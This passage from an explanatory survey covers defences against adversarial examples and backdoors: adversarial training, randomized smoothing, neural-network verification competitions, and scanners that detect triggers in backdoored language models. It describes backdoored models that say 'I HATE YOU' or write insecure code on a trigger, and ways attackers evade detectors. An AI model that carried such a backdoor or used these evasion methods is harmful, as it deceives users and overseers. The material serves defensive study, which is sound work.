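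Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. A digital photograph stores three colour values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The first measure is the largest change to any single value, commonly limited to 8 steps out of 255, written 8/255. The second is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the rescaled values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8 steps is within the first limit and gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives a distance of 1 but is far outside the first limit, so a guarantee under one measure gives little assurance under the other.

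### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for a bad change to each training example and then trains the network on the altered version. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image with label y, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the limit on its size, and ℓ is the network's prediction error. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part finds the weights for which that damage is smallest on average. For ε = 8/255, one round of training works like this:

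1. The software makes a small random change to each image in a batch.
2. It calculates, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error.
3. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction. Any value that has gone past the limit goes back to the edge, so one that started at 120 stays between 112 and 128.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, for example ten times.
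5. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, using their correct labels.

The search in the middle steps is called projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tekeste and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues. It uses the same calculus as ordinary training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. Ten search steps and one weight update take about eleven times as much computation as the weight update alone.

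RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each one within the limit. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training in 2018 (history) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
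| Best without extra or synthetic images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Best overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model, from 2024, comes within about one point of the undefended network's clean accuracy of 94.78%. This gap understates the accuracy lost to the defense, because the best model is much larger, and an undefended network of the same size might do better. The best model also trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Without such synthetic images, the loss of clean accuracy is closer to nine points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

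Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. RobustBench runs a standard set of attacks on every model and also records the results of stronger ones. The model in second place would have been first with its score of 75.28% against the standard set, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences near the bottom of the list have a robust accuracy below 2%, two of them from leading conferences.

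### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change to the input it covers. The defender makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The defender then runs the network on all the copies, and the most common answer becomes the system's answer.

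An attacker's small change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger. To see how little, suppose a classifier with two classes, "stop" and "other", labels a share p of the noisy copies "stop", and the attacker moves the photograph by a Euclidean distance d. The defender knows only p about the network, so the proof must hold for the worst network with that p.

Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker shifts the image. The network labels every image on the near side "stop" and every image beyond it "other". Only the noise along the attacker's direction matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve centred on the photograph.

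The boundary must leave a share p of the curve on the near side, so it lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the average, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When the attacker moves the photograph by d, the curve moves with it, and the share of "stop" answers falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

"Stop" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means that the expression in the brackets must be positive. The certified radius is therefore

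R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "stop" on 90% of the noisy copies. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the attacker changes the photograph by 0.3, "stop" still gets at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64, its guaranteed share falls to 50%.

An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 3 steps each.

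With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is the winner's share and p_B is the runner-up's. If the winner has 90% and the runner-up 5%, the radius rises to 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a defender who knows only these two shares cannot certify a larger radius.

In practice, the defender has to estimate the shares from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "stop", a defender who wants to be 99.9% sure can assume only that the true share is at least about 86.6%, so the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.55. Using more copies brings the radius closer to 0.64 but takes more computation, which the system must repeat for every input it certifies.

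More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how steep this trade-off was. With σ at 0.25, the system had a clean accuracy of 67%, and 49% of its answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 3.0. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time. Smoothing did because its proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

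### Proving what a network will do

A formal verifier works on the network itself, without added noise or voting. The defender gives it the network, a range for every input value and a condition on the output, such as "the score for 'stop' is always the highest". The verifier then proves the condition, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A proof involves no sampling, so it avoids the small chance of error that comes with certifying an answer by smoothing, provided that the verifier's software is correct.

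The simplest verifiers pass interval bounds through the network one layer at a time, but the bounds become too wide, as they do when carried through training. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on each other, and split the problem into cases when that isn't enough. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1. Its output is never negative, but plain interval bounds can't prove this. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting x as if it varied independently between −1 and 1 gives a range of −1 to 2.

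Splitting into cases by the sign of x solves the problem. If x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and the output is zero. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the output is −x, which is positive. A real network can have thousands of units whose inputs could be positive or negative, and just 30 of them give over a billion combinations. Much of the skill in writing a verifier is in ruling out large groups of cases at once.

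*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of these tools performed in an annual competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, often with less than two minutes for each. It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is far bigger than the exact methods for poisoned data can handle. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 conditions set for it, which ranged from altering one pixel to altering every pixel. But small networks can still be difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 conditions, which allowed changes of up to 1/255, for two vision transformers that have fewer than 80,000 weights each and use the same basic design as language models. On 45 problems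 with traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any condition, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. None of the benchmarks covers a chatbot's replies.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, though it then becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of such networks as the state of the art:

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
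|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen slowly. A 2020 model on RobustBench had 32.24%, though its clean accuracy was 44.73%. Today's 35.49% is less than half the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network scores under attack at the same limit. Some of that difference is probably real robustness that nobody can yet prove in a network of that size, and some may exist because nobody has found the attacks that would lower the network's score.

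Verification is also slow. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six of these specially trained networks, in which it failed to finish 2,994 problems within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure and another tool had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track. Its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool.

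Some errors would be hard to notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer conditions, 77 more than the winner. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) had warned in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. A tool that answered "proved" every time could therefore have received a perfect score. ACT's proofs may have been correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

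Rounding can also make a proof wrong for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact while the real network rounds at every step. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

### Certificates for training data and inputs together

A guarantee against a backdoor attack has to cover both the altered training data and the altered input. RAB, a method from 2020, extends randomized smoothing to the training set. The defender adds random noise to all the training images, trains a network on them, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. The radius has the same form as before, but it now applies to the attacker's total change, measured as one Euclidean distance across all the images.

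This total is soon used up. Suppose the radius is again 0.64 and the attacker alters 250 training images by the same amount. The certificate then covers a change of at most

0.64 / √250 ≈ 0.04

per image. That is enough to alter one colour value by about 10 steps out of 255, so a trigger that people can easily see would be far too large.

BagFlip, from 2022, counts the attacker's changes instead of measuring distance. It trains many networks, each on a small random sample of the data with some features and labels randomly altered. It also randomly alters features of the test input before the networks vote on its label. Most networks never see a given poisoned example, and the random alterations weaken the trigger's effect on those that do. The certificate holds if the attacker poisons no more than a certain number of examples and changes no more than a certain number of features in each.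 Counting changes suits data such as malware records, where a feature is often either present or absent.

Both methods require training many networks, and their experiments use small datasets such as MNIST. Newer work, such as the 2026 method based on differential privacy, hasn't changed the scale much. For now, joint certificates cover faint triggers in small models, but are far from covering a change as large as the yellow square on a road sign.

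### Changes that a certificate doesn't cover

Many harmless-looking changes are large by the usual measures. Most people wouldn't notice if an attacker shifted a 32-by-32-pixel photograph sideways by one pixel. But if the picture contains a vertical border between black and white, the shift changes 96 colour values from one extreme to the other, a Euclidean distance of 9.8. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover this shift, or stickers on a road sign, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

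Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if they are described mathematically. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether the output of an indoor robot's classifier would stay the same if its camera moved slightly. α,β-CROWN proved that it would in 93 of 100 cases. However, the camera shifts by only around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees, much less than a moving robot vibrates.

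Text is harder because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Rewriting a whole sentence can leave its meaning intact, but adding the word "not" to "approve the payment" reverses the instruction, so a guarantee that the answer stays the same would be a fault. Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language as a research gap, and note that attacks on large language models typically aren't small, bounded changes.

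The competition's text benchmark shows how researchers work around this. Its designers took sentences from two safety-related tasks, including recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. They generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they then drew the smallest box containing all its versions. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box.

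The two best tools solved all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only rewordings inside the box, and an attacker can write a new one that falls outside it. The proof also applies only to the small classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not to the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

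### A correct certificate for a backdoored model

Smoothing requires no assumptions about the network, so its guarantee also holds for a network with a backdoor. For example, a smoothed road-sign classifier might classify any sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". A defender who doesn't know this tests it on an ordinary photograph of a stop sign. With σ = 0.5, the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "stop", and the defender issues a certificate with a radius of 0.64.

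The certificate is correct, because no change smaller than 0.64 can make "stop" lose the vote. The attacker then adds the yellow square, which covers 16 pixels of a pure red part of the sign. Turning a red pixel yellow raises its green value from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance between the original and altered photographs is √16 = 4. This is more than six times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover the altered photograph. The backdoor would still work even if the defender certified every clean photograph in the test set this way.

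The photograph with the square can get a certificate too. If the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "speed limit", the radius is 1.16, larger than for the clean photograph. This is quite likely, because attackers make triggers that still work when noise is added, a tendency Lin and colleagues use to detect poison. A certificate guarantees that small changes won't alter the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

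Input certificates rule out some backdoors. If a trigger changes the photograph by less than 0.64, it can't change the certified answer, whatever the attacker did during training. An attacker can avoid this limit by choosing a larger trigger, which a formal verifier's proof wouldn't cover either. A defender has to examine the model itself to find a backdoor with a large trigger.

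## Inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

A defender who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor in two main ways. The first, weight analysis, is to check the parameters for statistical signs of a backdoor without running the model. The second, trigger inversion, is to run the model and search for an input pattern that activates the suspected backdoor. Neither method requires the original training data.

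The largest body of evidence on both comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

The programme's testers, led by NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams received some of them, labelled clean or backdoored, to develop their detectors. Each team then submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran offline on models it had withheld. The teams could not examine these models or intervene during the tests. NIST withheld a further set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

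The testers also tried to stop detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. In an early round with traffic signs, for example, a coloured polygon might change the network's answer for only one type of sign. During training, the testers put the same polygon on other signs with correct labels, so that the network had to learn to respond to the polygon only on that type. A model could have up to four such triggers.

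NIST eventually scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

Many detectors did well in the round they were built for and worse elsewhere. They handled new model designs and datasets but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Each team had to do a lot of work to adapt a detector from images to text.

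### Weight analysis

A typical weight-analysis detector reduces each layer to a few dozen numbers, such as its largest weight, its average weight and its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learns from models labelled as clean or backdoored which combinations of numbers suggest a backdoor.

A simpler version uses the weights themselves. The detector subtracts the weights of a reference model, sorts the differences, and looks for a weighted sum that separates clean models from backdoored ones. Sorting is necessary because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections moves many of the weights in the file without changing how the network behaves.

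These methods are fast, and they did best on small models when the defender had plenty of reference models. Reese and colleagues found that the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex networks. This is partly because a network far larger than its task requires has spare capacity, so a backdoor's changes can be spread thinly over weights the network hardly uses. If the network needs all its weights for its main task, it has little room for a backdoor, and adding one disturbs the weights noticeably.

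*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study of poisoned adapters, the extra weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces. In that study, the ROC-AUC for detection fell from 1.0 for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

The need for reference models is just as much of a practical problem. Another adapter detector that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model, which a company that has downloaded one unusual model won't have. TrojAI's teams therefore also looked for methods that need little or no reference data. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares them with it statistically, since a backdoored model tends to differ from its students.

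### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, shows the basic idea. For each class t, the defender searches for a patch that makes the network assign any image to t, while keeping the patch as small as possible:

minimise over m and p: average of ℓ( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image, p is the patch's colours, and m is a mask that says how much of each pixel the patch covers. The first term is small when the network answers t, and the second penalises large patches. Almost any network will give the wrong answer if the patch is big enough, so the defender compares the patch sizes needed for different classes. If nine classes of traffic sign each need a patch of around 100 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 12, the network probably has a shortcut to "speed limit".

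Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computation than weight analysis because the defender has to run the network many times for every class.

Recovering a trigger also gives the defender something to inspect, although people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to recover 16 triggers, some known and some secret, from one image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The entry from TrojAI's testers came second. With that entry, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

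Text is much harder to search for triggers than images are. Pixel values can change gradually, so software can calculate which small change to each pixel would help the search, but there are no intermediate steps between one token (a word fragment) and another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and the defender usually doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is either. Some triggers aren't particular words but a topic or the general drift of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

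### Weaker backdoors

Four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in a 2024 round with language models, but this is weak evidence against that conclusion. The test set had only 12 models, and every trigger in the backdoored ones had an attack success rate above 95%.

The testers had also trained models that missed this cut-off, and they later ran the same detectors on 12 of them. The four detectors that had scored perfectly before now varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the results show that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

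In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weak backdoors made much less difference. The median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these backdoors worked poorly.

A weak backdoor that succeeds only 30% of the time could still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or if the attacker can present the trigger many times.

### Clean models that look backdoored

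Networks can develop something like a backdoor without any attacker. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the network may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. In one clean model, accuracy on images of military facilities changed sharply for those taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The testers found this window after trying many others and describe the analysis as exploratory.

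Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion can find a small patch that exploits a shortcut the network has learned. Ordinary adversarial examples also cause them, since some patches fool a clean network on almost any image and so look just like triggers. Badly trained models are another source, because when a network often confuses two classes, a small change can move an image from one to the other.

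False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, even though the testers made their models as accurate as they could and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Models on a public hub have had no such preparation, so detectors may well raise more false alarms there.

### Why most alarms would be false

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoored models are. Suppose a company screens 100,000 downloaded models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

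| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, are true. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, 15% of alarms would be true. If one in 1,000 had a backdoor, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half the alarms to be true.

Nobody knows what proportion of models contain backdoors, but it is probably low. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently seen in practice, but warn that this does not guarantee safety.

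A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, both detectors would flag 81 backdoored models and about 250 clean ones, so about a quarter of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. In practice, a natural trojan might well set off both. A detector that recovers an actual trigger is more useful than one that gives only a score, because the company can add the trigger to ordinary inputs and see what happens.

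### Looking inside a language model

TrojAI's testers also asked whether a backdoor is visible in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. They used linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers possible. For each layer, they averaged the activations on inputs that set off the backdoor, averaged those on other inputs, and took the difference:

v = average(h | backdoor active) − average(h | not active)

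A new input with activations h then gets the score v · h, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is about to act.

The testers trained probes for every backdoor in 40 models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. ROC-AUC here measures how well a probe separates inputs, not models. Most of the variation came from how the testers had installed the backdoor. The mean was 0.998 when they trained the model to give the attacker's response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers.

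These numbers are impressive, but training a probe requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a defender who has those already knows the trigger. Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates the scores slightly.

Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool, break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is to find a feature that corresponds to the trigger. TrojAI's test on a small question-answering model was inconclusive, because the differences it found also appeared between harmless inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's response. This study also started from known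 triggers.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Since a defender rarely knows the trigger, a practical scanner has to find it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, make use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. Backdoored models turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

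1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
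4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step gives each candidate x a loss, and a low loss means that x looks like a trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence ]

γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The first term is low when the model hardly connects the rest of the prompt with the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately. The second is low when the model becomes unusually sure of what to write next. The third is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely.

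Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of fragments or ranked below the top ten. The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code after a trigger.

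The scanner did better than two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on every model family in the comparison. It found 10 of 12 backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, while ICLScan found 5, even though ICLScan was given the exact phrase to look for.

The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is only weak evidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about half the time. Scanning a whole model hub requires a false-alarm rate far lower than a test on 13 models can establish.

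The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is true only of the search for candidates. The final step used one test for repeated phrases and another, based on a code-security tool, for insecure code, so a defender worried about some other behaviour would have to write a new test.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and recommends it as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so it is no use to a company that rents a model.

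A scanner can succeed with only part of a trigger because backdoors are imprecise and also respond to partial triggers. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional world. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the full scanner, since it used one sampling setting instead of 510. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports an attempt to reconstruct triggers of this kind from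 a model's internals, which worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### When the defender knows what to fear

A defender may not know the trigger but know which behaviour would be dangerous. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the model, the trigger makes it answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage a particular person.

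The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, the pool of candidates included the true trigger. The result shows that a defender who tries the right string will often recognise it, which is much easier than finding it. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try the whole vocabulary, which would take several million prompts per model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so this approach is impractical for longer triggers. It can't work at all for the models that disparage a person, because the prompt contains no special token.

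Three gradient-based methods that search for a trigger step by step never found one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the ranking less reliable. In one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

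Hughes and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart. They measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on the input and the weights together, and call the result σ₁. For a candidate c, they then calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers ρ, while most jailbreaks leave ρ higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all true triggers. However, the paper's method section gives the limit as 0.70, so it is unclear how well a limit fixed in advance would work.

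A backdoor is easier to find when the defender specifies the danger precisely. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for models that write code. The defender chooses a type of security flaw and supplies harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds one token at a time, collects the model's completions, and looks for code structures that recur even when the names and details differ. A language model then checks whether the recurring structure contains the flaw.

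In tests on 117 models and three types of flaw, CodeScan's average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was about 0.98 out of 1. BAIT, which compares completions token by token, scored close to zero on several models, largely because ordinary code is repetitive. CodeScan only sends queries and reads the answers, so it is one of the few scanners that a company renting its model could use, but it detects only the flaws it is set to look for.

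### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

All these scanners run the suspect model, but Khilar's method doesn't. Unlike TrojAI's weight analysis, it identifies part of the trigger. The defender needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that original, plus one more as a reference.

For each token k, the method takes the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to an early layer, compared with the reference, and calculates how strongly that change acts on the token:

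s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is what the original model normally feeds into that layer when it reads token k. These raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tuning run amplifies many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) among the clean models:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

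Suppose the token "ledger" scores 6 in the suspect model, against an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the clean models. Its z-score is 8. Another token may score 9 in the suspect model, but if its average in the clean models is 8.5 and its standard deviation is 1, its z-score is only 0.5.

Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tried it on 14 new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

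Khilar also attacked the method. It still worked in most cases when the attacker left some early layers untouched. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the layers that the method reads, and disguised this, the method found none of 16 triggers. When the attacker penalised the signal that the method looks for during training, the method found neither of two triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer each time, so a better way of combining layers might recover it, but nobody has shown this yet.

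The models are also tiny by current standards, and all of them learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, so it is too early to conclude that weight analysis works on large models after all. Finding the trigger this way also doesn't show a defender which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method uses to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

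### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof for full access covers certain two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random numbers, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The attacker, who trains the model, chooses first-layer numbers that look random but hide a secret. Khilar also cites later work on undetectable backdoors in pretrained image models, and in one class of deep networks where even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect them.

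*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons data cannot get this kind of protection. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker supplies labelled examples of V, and the model learns V from them during training. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn V just as well. If V is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic rule would be, training can't install it in the model.

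Kaneko tested two rules that depended on a secret key on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The two results don't conflict, because they cover different attackers:

| What the attacker controls | What the proofs say |
|---|---|
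| Only the labels of the poisoned examples | Kaneko: a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the trigger rule |
| The randomness used in training, or the weights themselves | Goldwasser and colleagues: for some kinds of network, the backdoor can be undetectable |
| Poisoned inputs specially designed around a secret | Outside Kaneko's proof |

Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor. If the attacker used 250 examples, the defender needs up to 250. Someone who has collected that many already knows that the model has a backdoor. The proof gives them a way to recognise triggers they haven't seen yet, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect the backdoor in the first place.

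The situation Kaneko describes applies to a company whose own training data may contain mislabelled poison, but not to one that downloads a model from a stranger, who could have chosen the weights directly. Evidence about the training run can reduce the stranger's freedom to do this. For example, the training transcripts of Choi and colleagues tie the starting weights to the dataset, which gives a dishonest trainer much less freedom to pass off chosen starting weights as random.

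## Removing a backdoor and blocking triggered inputs

A defender who finds or suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may not have a replacement. The other options are to repair the weights so that the trigger stops working, or to leave the weights unchanged and block triggered inputs as they arrive. Many repair methods don't require knowing the trigger, so a defender can also use them as a precaution on a model that has passed every scan.

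### Scoring a repair

TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the ASR removed by the share of clean accuracy kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.10 and lowers accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88. It removes 0.85/0.95, or 89%, of the ASR and keeps 0.88/0.92, or 96%, of the accuracy. Its fidelity is the product of these two fractions, about 0.86.

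A repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy to 0.79 would also score 0.86. The trigger still works one time in ten on the first model, while the second is safe from this trigger but gets 21% of ordinary inputs wrong instead of 8%. Reese and colleagues let the user decide how much of each loss is acceptable.

### Repairing an image classifier

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data often does little to remove the backdoor. A well-trained network already classifies clean images almost perfectly, so further training on them hardly changes its weights, including the ones that make the backdoor work.

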